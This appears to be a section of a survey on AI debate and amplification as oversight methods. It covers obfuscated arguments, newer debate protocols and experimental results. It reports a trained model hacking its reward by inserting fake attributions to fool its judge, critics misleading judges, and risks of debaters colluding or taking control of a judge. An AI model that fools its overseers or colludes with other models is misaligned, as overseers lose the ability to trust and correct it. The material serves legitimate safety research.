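Even when a question has a tree of reasons that a person could check, the opponent may not know which part is false. In the debate about the primes up to 1,000, Bob beat Alice because he could count the primes in each half of the range and see which of her figures was wrong. If he were instead sure that her conclusion was false but couldn't tell which step was wrong, he might pick a sound step for the judge to examine. The judge examines only one step, so Alice would then win. An obfuscated argument is a false argument, split into many steps, whose flaw neither debater can locate efficiently.

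### Physics debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe running into this problem while testing debate with human players. As Barnes explained to Filan, people who knew a lot of physics debated the answers to physics problems, and online workers who knew little physics judged the debates. The team accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

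Dishonest debaters used several ordinary tricks, and the team changed the rules to block each one. To prevent evasion, the team required debaters to state separate claims and then argue about one of them. Some debaters used an ambiguous word and decided later what it meant, so the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word came up. With AI debaters, developers could question a saved copy of the model instead.

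The new rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question the team had studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team wrote out only part of two honest arguments, and each already had about 20 to 30 steps. An error in any of many steps could undermine the whole argument. In one comparison, the debaters' largest disagreement about a step small enough to judge was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

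The team had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so a fresh expert might have found some. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had plenty of easier tactics. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that finding the best reply might take too much computation. The experiments added evidence that people can exploit this difficulty on ordinary questions, with arguments that look much like honest ones.

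### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Nobody had found those primes at the time, but a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. One debater, Alice, claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these statements is false. If he could reliably say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that.

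Bob can defend his answer by proving that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that one step of his proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Every step of Bob's proof is true, and so is almost every step of Alice's argument, so a judge who checks a few steps will probably find no mistake in either. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble, because a judge might see that errors in Bob's proof would be much easier to find, a clue that was missing from the physics arguments.

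They also gave a recipe in formal logic that works for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, such as whether it rained in Lisbon on a certain day in 1650. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if it rained in Lisbon that day, Alice's second assertion is false, and if it didn't, her first is. Exactly one is false, but Bob doesn't know which. Alice can defend both in a similar way with more unsettled statements, giving her four assertions, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, still only one of them false, and Bob can only guess which.

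In a real debate, Alice picks statements that an honest debater might make, each about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The statements have to seem relevant, because nobody would accept the weather in Lisbon as evidence about an iceberg.

Bob could tell the judge that the whole argument looks like a trick. But his suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and sensing that this approach leads to confusion, and he can't prove that to someone without the same experience. The judge also can't reject every argument that differs from the debater's real reasons, because honest experts have to spell out for laypeople what they recognize immediately.

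Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make it wrong. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either sort.

This was much less than they had hoped for. They had earlier shown that debaters with unlimited computing power could use cross-examination to solve problems in NEXP, which contains everything in PSPACE. With debaters limited to polynomial time, they now expected debate to solve only problems in MA. For these problems, one party writes out a whole argument of polynomial length, and the judge checks it quickly using random choices.

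### The same problem in amplification

Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments might limit amplification too. The reasoning, according to a reply in the discussion of their post, was that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A worker might ask whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor below X and whether it has one above X. If the model finds no factor and answers "no" both times, the worker wrongly concludes that the number is prime. A tree with this kind of error can look just like one that reaches the right answer, and the only sure way to tell them apart may be to expand every branch. A later reader could not find the fuller post promised in the reply.

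The physics experiments didn't test amplification directly. Barnes told Filan that debate is much easier to try out with people. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 people, since none of them may know what the others have seen, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported passages. The reply was that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved theorems about a similar scheme in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They called it doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

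Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. A person checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw inside a large, unexplained claim, because every step is small enough for Bob to check. The method covers any question whose answer has a written argument of polynomial length that a patient person could check in full. The honest debater has a winning strategy even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If human verdicts are predictable, the number of verdicts needed does not grow with the argument's length.

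People often disagree, so the paper also covers verdicts that vary from person to person. In its example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as flawed. She estimates that three-quarters of human raters would agree with excluding it. If Bob objects, raters vote on that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate.

The number of votes required grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on human verdicts. If K is 5, changing the probability of every verdict by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most five points. The number of votes doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but even when K is 1, the paper's settings require about 20 million votes on the disputed step. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises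 that figure.

The main weakness is the length of what Alice has to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short when the version a person can judge is far too long to produce. If the length of the human version were the cube of the AI's, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. A debater defending a large piece of software would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up much of debate's original appeal, which was that the debaters would follow one path through a tree too large to write out.

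### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to following one path but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in the next round, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong.

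Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, which fits his view that the main claim is false because he expects exactly one of the ten to fail. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim and say that 90% is too low, but Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by at most about one point. Alice therefore earns very little and Bob wins, whereas in the older game Bob loses when neither debater can find the flaw.

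The new rules make things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can reject a true claim by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. In the earlier example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 do, Bob can deny the claim only by maintaining that at least 17 of those 66 don't, which means doubting them by about 26% on average. Alice can then pick one of the papers and earn a good reward for correcting him. If only 50 papers support the claim, Bob can deny it by doubting each of them by 2%, and Alice gains almost nothing by correcting an error that small.

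Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition stable if small errors about the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. An honest Alice will win if she can find one stable decomposition and answer all the questions in it. If she can find only fragile ones, she may lose even when both debaters know she is right. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability, so the requirement reduces the number of questions debate can answer without making false answers easier to defend.

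The theorem guarantees less than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then picks the best response. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The result also holds only on average, so Alice may still be wrong on a small share of questions. For her to be right at least 95% of the time in a debate with three levels and a stability parameter of 4, the theorem requires that her decompositions be stable and that she be able to answer everything in them. Each condition may fail on at most about one question in 25,600.

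The work the theorem allows Bob also grows quickly with the number of subclaims. For q subclaims per step, the formula includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For 99 it would be about 10^89, so the guarantee is practical only when each claim splits into very few parts. The proof also relies on the true answers, which developers don't have, to calculate a good strategy for Bob and so show that one exists. Ordinary training would have to find such a strategy some other way.

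An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but said that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the title was a bit misleading. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

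### A judge who reads 20 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscation. Under that assumption, Bob could factor RSA-2048, and the honest debater can force the right verdict against any opponent. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

The paper's logarithmic limit on what the judge must read applies to exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the question. The judge can't read much less than this if the answer depends on every bit of the question. For a million-bit question of this kind, she has to read at least 20 bits, and choosing bits at random saves her no more than about three. Her reading time is therefore a small part of the problem,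 and the main difficulty is finding a debater who can tell her where to look.

### Checking papers at random

In the protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, Bob doesn't need to know where to look for the flaw. The protocol covers the same stable questions as prover-estimator debate and gives a stronger guarantee.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a majority of the 99 papers support her conclusion, and lists 66 as supporting it. Since the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misreported at least 66 − 49 = 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of them first, his chance of picking a misreported paper is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than a quarter.

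If Alice lists only 50 papers, a random pick might have just a one-in-50 chance of finding the decisive error. This is why Bob may object to an argument that is too sensitive. If the rules limit sensitivity to 4, Alice loses at once.

To measure sensitivity, Li and colleagues give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, such that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When Alice lists 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to change the result, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. When she lists 50, one error is enough, so each paper gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, the subclaim he picks is false with probability at least 1/ρ.

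The debate continues on whichever subclaim he picks. Whether a paper supports the conclusion might depend on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. The full tree would have 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. With a sensitivity limit of 4 at each of the three levels, a run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. An honest Alice who meets the protocol's conditions never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. The chance that a false claim goes uncaught in n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 191 runs.

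Each of the check's 191 runs ends with one human judgment. Alice has to answer 99 subquestions at each of the three levels, or 297 per run and at most 56,727 in total. Doubly-efficient debate on the same tree would need one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. This should make training easier than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy changes with Alice's. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, not just on average. But Alice must still be able to find a decomposition with low sensitivity and answer all the questions in it.

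The theorem treats the human judge's verdict as correct by definition, which matters when a single loss is enough to reject an answer. If the judge randomly got 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 runs about 85% of the time. Developers would have to tolerate a few losses before rejecting an answer, and would then need more runs to catch a liar.

In the table, q is the number of subclaims at each step, d is the number of levels, and ρ is the limit on sensitivity.

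| Protocol | Questions covered | Guarantee | Cost to the judge | Cost to the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Those with a full written argument that a person could check | The honest side has a winning strategy against any opponent | A number of verdicts that doesn't grow with the argument's length | About as much work as writing the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Those with a stable decomposition that Alice can find and answer | Alice is right on most questions in a Stackelberg equilibrium | One final question per debate, and about ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | Bob's work grows with 2^(3q) |
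| *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) | PSPACE/poly | The honest side can always force the right verdict | A number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length | Unlimited |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | The same as prover-estimator debate | Honesty is a dominant strategy on every question | One verdict per run, and a few times ρ^d runs | Alice answers q subquestions at each of d levels per run |

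### A limit that better rules cannot remove

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If each step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a judge who wants to be wrong with a probability of no more than ε needs at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgments. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, that is 0.9 × 64 = 57.6, or 58 judgments. The 191 runs in the example are therefore about three times the minimum.

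The proof starts with a true argument and a judge who can ask for m human judgments. Because the conclusion is sensitive, some set of bottom-level answers would overturn it if they were different, and the judge looks at any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If those answers are different, the judge sees exactly what she saw before unless she looks at one of them, so she approves a false conclusion. To be right 95% of the time in both situations, she has to look at one of them at least 90% of the time. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge, and shows her the whole tree.

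This bound does not make the obfuscated arguments of 2020 any easier to check. In the logical recipe, each claim rests on two others that must both be true, so the sensitivity is 2 at every step. After ten rounds, ρ^d is 1,024, the same as the number of statements at the bottom. The judge needs at least 922 judgments to tell a sound argument of this shape from one with a single hidden flaw, which means checking nearly every statement. The newer protocols reject such arguments by limiting how much sensitivity they accept, so they also reject honest arguments of the same shape.

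Mathematical proofs usually have this structure, because one false step can invalidate them. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Debate would then handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, where a few errors matter less. It is unknown whether the questions people most need answered can be divided this way.

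The lower bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If they were all the same, a single judgment would settle them. More importantly, it assumes that human judgment is a black box. The judge can ask for a verdict on any question, but nobody can look inside the process that produces it or use a known rule to infer one verdict from others. Earlier theoretical work on debate also treated human judgment as a black box.

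Computer scientists have much stronger results for computations whose code is available. Given the code, a quick verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover it doesn't trust. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could work for human judgment, since it would require the equivalent of the code that people use to make decisions. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human verdicts would be enough, or whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

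## What have experiments with debate shown?

If the adversarial argument is right, a judge who hears two opponents should decide better than one who hears a single adviser, and a model trained to win debates should give better answers. Both benefits should also last as the debaters become more capable than the judge. Most experiments have tested only whether hearing a debate helps the judge decide.

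Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. In many studies the experimenters choose the answer, and half the time they choose a wrong one. This makes consultancy easy to beat, because a persuasive consultant that is wrong half the time pulls the judge's accuracy towards 50%. In a fairer version, open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

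The early experiments mostly hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. With AI systems in these roles, the figures were 78% and 80%, partly because the AI debaters quoted less evidence and repeated 35% of what they did quote. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone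 on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, but results on other tasks were mixed. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from debaters showing judges hidden evidence, which is easier than helping them check a hard argument.

### People as judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

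Consultancy did the most damage when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of those sessions. Debate protected people with mainstream views from this kind of mistake. Sceptics became more accurate after both debate and consultancy, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people, most of whom judged debates on subjects they were unlikely to know. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three statements each, of up to 100 words per statement. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody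 could learn from earlier ones.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who answered a question and then read a debate about it, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a consultant. The rise is statistically significant but somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because about half of it only brought accuracy up to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages also imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point gap between their final scores.

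Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer brought no further improvement. This supports Irving and colleagues' suggestion that several judges should vote, as long as they vote independently.

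A debater's style can still sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick in the judge's mind. Among 369 judges, these changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The effect of each tactic alone was too uncertain to establish.

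The experiment favored manipulation in two ways. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon. The result shows that rhetoric can still sway people who are reading a debate, but the experiment didn't test how well that rhetoric would work against an opponent trained to expose it.

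### AI models as judges

Developers would use models to judge most training debates, because people are too slow. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, the results depended on the judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so debate could add little and could sometimes confuse them.

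Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help. In experiments where researchers told some judges on each panel to start from a false belief about the topic, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Copies of one model tended to follow the majority, whichever side it was on.

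Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer the best evidence on when an AI judge benefits from debate. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, so they could check every verdict against the truth. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

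Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Share solved alone (debater, judge) | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
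| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The debater was better at solving the problems in all five pairs, so that advantage alone was not enough. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed correct verdicts from debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. It mostly summarised the critic's objection and treated it as testimony.

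Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. Removing the later rebuttals changed only 1–6% of verdicts and made no measurable difference to accuracy. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers who only need a verdict could ask for one independent critique instead of a full debate. The result supports a simpler claim than the adversarial argument makes, because the judge gained mostly from checking a good second opinion.

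The rule about the critic's advantage is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds mathematics and describes a minimum ability that judges need to benefit from debate.

### Training on debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so the judge's accuracy matters mainly because it affects what the debaters learn. Kenton and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, is the strongest test of training with debate so far. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward, so a model can learn to fool the judge instead of solving the task.

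The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, the team trained one model with the same judge and no Bob, and another on the true answers.

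Without Bob, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and at 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45%. More importantly, accuracy with Bob stayed near its peak as training went on. Where nobody knows the true answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment.

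When trained without its critic, Bob, the model Alice learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments into its solutions that were falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not develop these tricks when trained with Bob, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

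Bob behaved less well. He found real gaps in Alice's work, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that her errors were catastrophic. Telling him to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because his reward depended on defeating Alice. In a commentary on the paper, Kenton and colleagues accept some lying by Bob. They would deploy only Alice's first answer, and compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts.

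That defence works only if Bob can't mislead the judge. Before the team limited the length of Bob's critiques, Alice's accuracy collapsed during training. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to the judge being fooled unless developers restrict the players. They describe a concurrent experiment in which the trained model became more accurate while its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

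It is less clear whether Bob has to train at all. In preliminary trials, the same team found that critics who didn't learn alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment found otherwise, using a method that imitates training with less compute. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the results, and the researchers favoured the solutions that scored best. On programming problems, this made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge saw no critique, but more accurate when it saw one. Favouring the most damaging critiques, which imitates training Bob, made no measurable difference.

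The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten solutions applies far less pressure than a full training run, during which Alice can learn tricks that work against a critic who never changes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might start to matter during such a run. Its experiments also found that adding a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

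Researchers have barely tested the newer protocols meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. The failed training that Guan and Hou reported tested one of these protocols, prover-estimator debate. But their debaters had only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a capable model would learn.

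### When the debaters pull further ahead

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A player who is 400 points ahead should win ten games out of 11.

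The team took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. It then had the models play four oversight games against one another and rated each model separately as overseer and as the system being overseen. In debate, the judge was the overseer. On a set of questions that test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This is encouraging, because any persuasive skill that both debaters gain may cancel out. On another set of questions, though, more capable judges had almost no advantage either.

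Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of success when the general ratings differ by 400 points. They assumed that developers could close the gap in steps, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, and that every step had to succeed. With the best number of steps, the estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games, including 10.0% for one that involved finding hidden flaws in code.

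Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. At a gap of 400 points, debate's estimated success rate is 1.7 percentage points better than a coin toss. The estimate also assumes that the trends continue in a straight line, and it comes from debaters who had no training in debate. Debate with trained debaters might still succeed at this gap, but the estimate gives no reason to expect it.

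Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting Alice answer Bob's critique with their original judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice respond nearly restored the accuracy that training had reached with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful during training, or with weak judges, than the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest.

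Very weak AI judges gained nothing from debate in Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, and the weakest judge in Carro and colleagues' study did worse with it. People did improve, though the gap in ability between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably large. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps AI judges most when this gap is neither very small nor very large. They didn't vary the gap directly, and people differ from small language models in many other ways. The gap was modest in the training experiment, where the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself and the model it supervised peaked at 74.7%.

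### Premises without a test

The adversarial argument assumes the judge can correctly settle the last, smallest dispute. Most of these experiments never reached such a dispute, because the judge ruled on the whole question after a few speeches. In the mathematics training, judges had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, even if her reasoning contained a flaw. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a flaw may then have to solve the problem alone, which loses some of the advantage debate is supposed to provide.

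There is some evidence that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, at least when the opponent can find the error or quote the passage that disproves it. The experiments with AI debaters did not deliberately include cases where neither side could find the flaw, so they add nothing to what Barnes and Christiano's physics debates showed about obfuscated arguments. They also show that a bad objection can beat a good answer. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, Bob learned only slowly, although a separate test showed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too erratically for Bob to earn more reward by arguing for the truth.

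Bob had an advantage in the mathematics training because he could adapt his critique to a solution that Alice had already written. No experiment tested whether debaters inclined to collude would keep opposing each other. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. An instruction is easier to abandon than a goal that a model has learned and is trying to protect. They write in their commentary that debate training assumes the models are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

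The same experiment gives limited evidence that training can settle into stable play. The team matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. After about 40% of training, neither side clearly kept improving, and there was no obvious cycle of learning and forgetting. But debaters can stop improving without being near an equilibrium, and none of these experiments tested for exploration hacking.

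Researchers counted correct answers to questions about mathematics, code, puzzles, texts and facts, but no experiment tested whether honest answers are enough for safety. Researchers didn't measure whether debate training makes a model less likely to deceive its users or sabotage its work, a question Kenton and colleagues leave to future research. They also didn't test for the hidden influence on the judge that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes.

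## How does each scheme respond to the same fault?

The same fault can do different damage in amplification and debate, even if both use the same model. Suppose a city asks whether an old bridge is safe to reopen. In amplification, workers answer small questions about its cables, deck and inspection records, and other workers combine the answers. In debate, Alice says the bridge is safe, Bob says it isn't, and a judge who can't read every record decides between them.

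### One persuasive message

Suppose one inspection record contains a persuasive but wrong argument that the cracks are harmless. In the tree, a worker reads the record, believes the argument and reports its conclusion to the worker above, who may never see the record. The error then passes up the tree unless inputs are so small that no worker reads enough of the argument to believe it. No worker in the tree is rewarded for questioning it.

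Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that a second route for the evidence prevents many failures, but mostly ones the teams would have detected anyway. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), researchers interfered with messages between agents, for example by not delivering them. Hierarchical teams, which resemble a tree, succeeded at 3.2% of their tasks, while teams whose later agents also received the evidence directly succeeded at 53.0%. Undetected failures made up about 17% of runs in both kinds of team. An amplification tree could create a second route by giving the record to two workers, though copies of one model would probably both believe the argument.

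Having the right evidence somewhere in the system may not be enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs, in which a mistake typically passed through five recorded steps before its effects showed. In 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence against the mistake and didn't use it. Since all of these runs failed, the figures don't show how often teams correct themselves.

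In debate, Alice can quote the argument to the judge, but Bob has read the same record and can win by explaining what is wrong with the argument, if the judge believes him. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could afterwards identify the side that had used manipulative rhetoric. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, against 63% of the others). A warning from Bob might therefore help, although the readers who noticed the manipulation may just have been more careful.

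Judges in that experiment were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so differences in difficulty among the four stories may explain part of the gap.

A message that could take control of the judge would be more dangerous. Irving and colleagues hoped that developers would notice early attempts, because a debater that learned such an attack might suddenly start winning every time it spoke first. An amplification tree has no win rate, so its developers would not have a similar warning.

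### A blind spot that every copy shares

Suppose the model knows nothing about a kind of corrosion that weakens cables from the inside. Every worker in the tree overlooks it, and so do both debaters if they are copies of the same model.

Amplification's usual defence against unreliable workers is to give several of them the same question, which *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* calls reliability amplification. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time.

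Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

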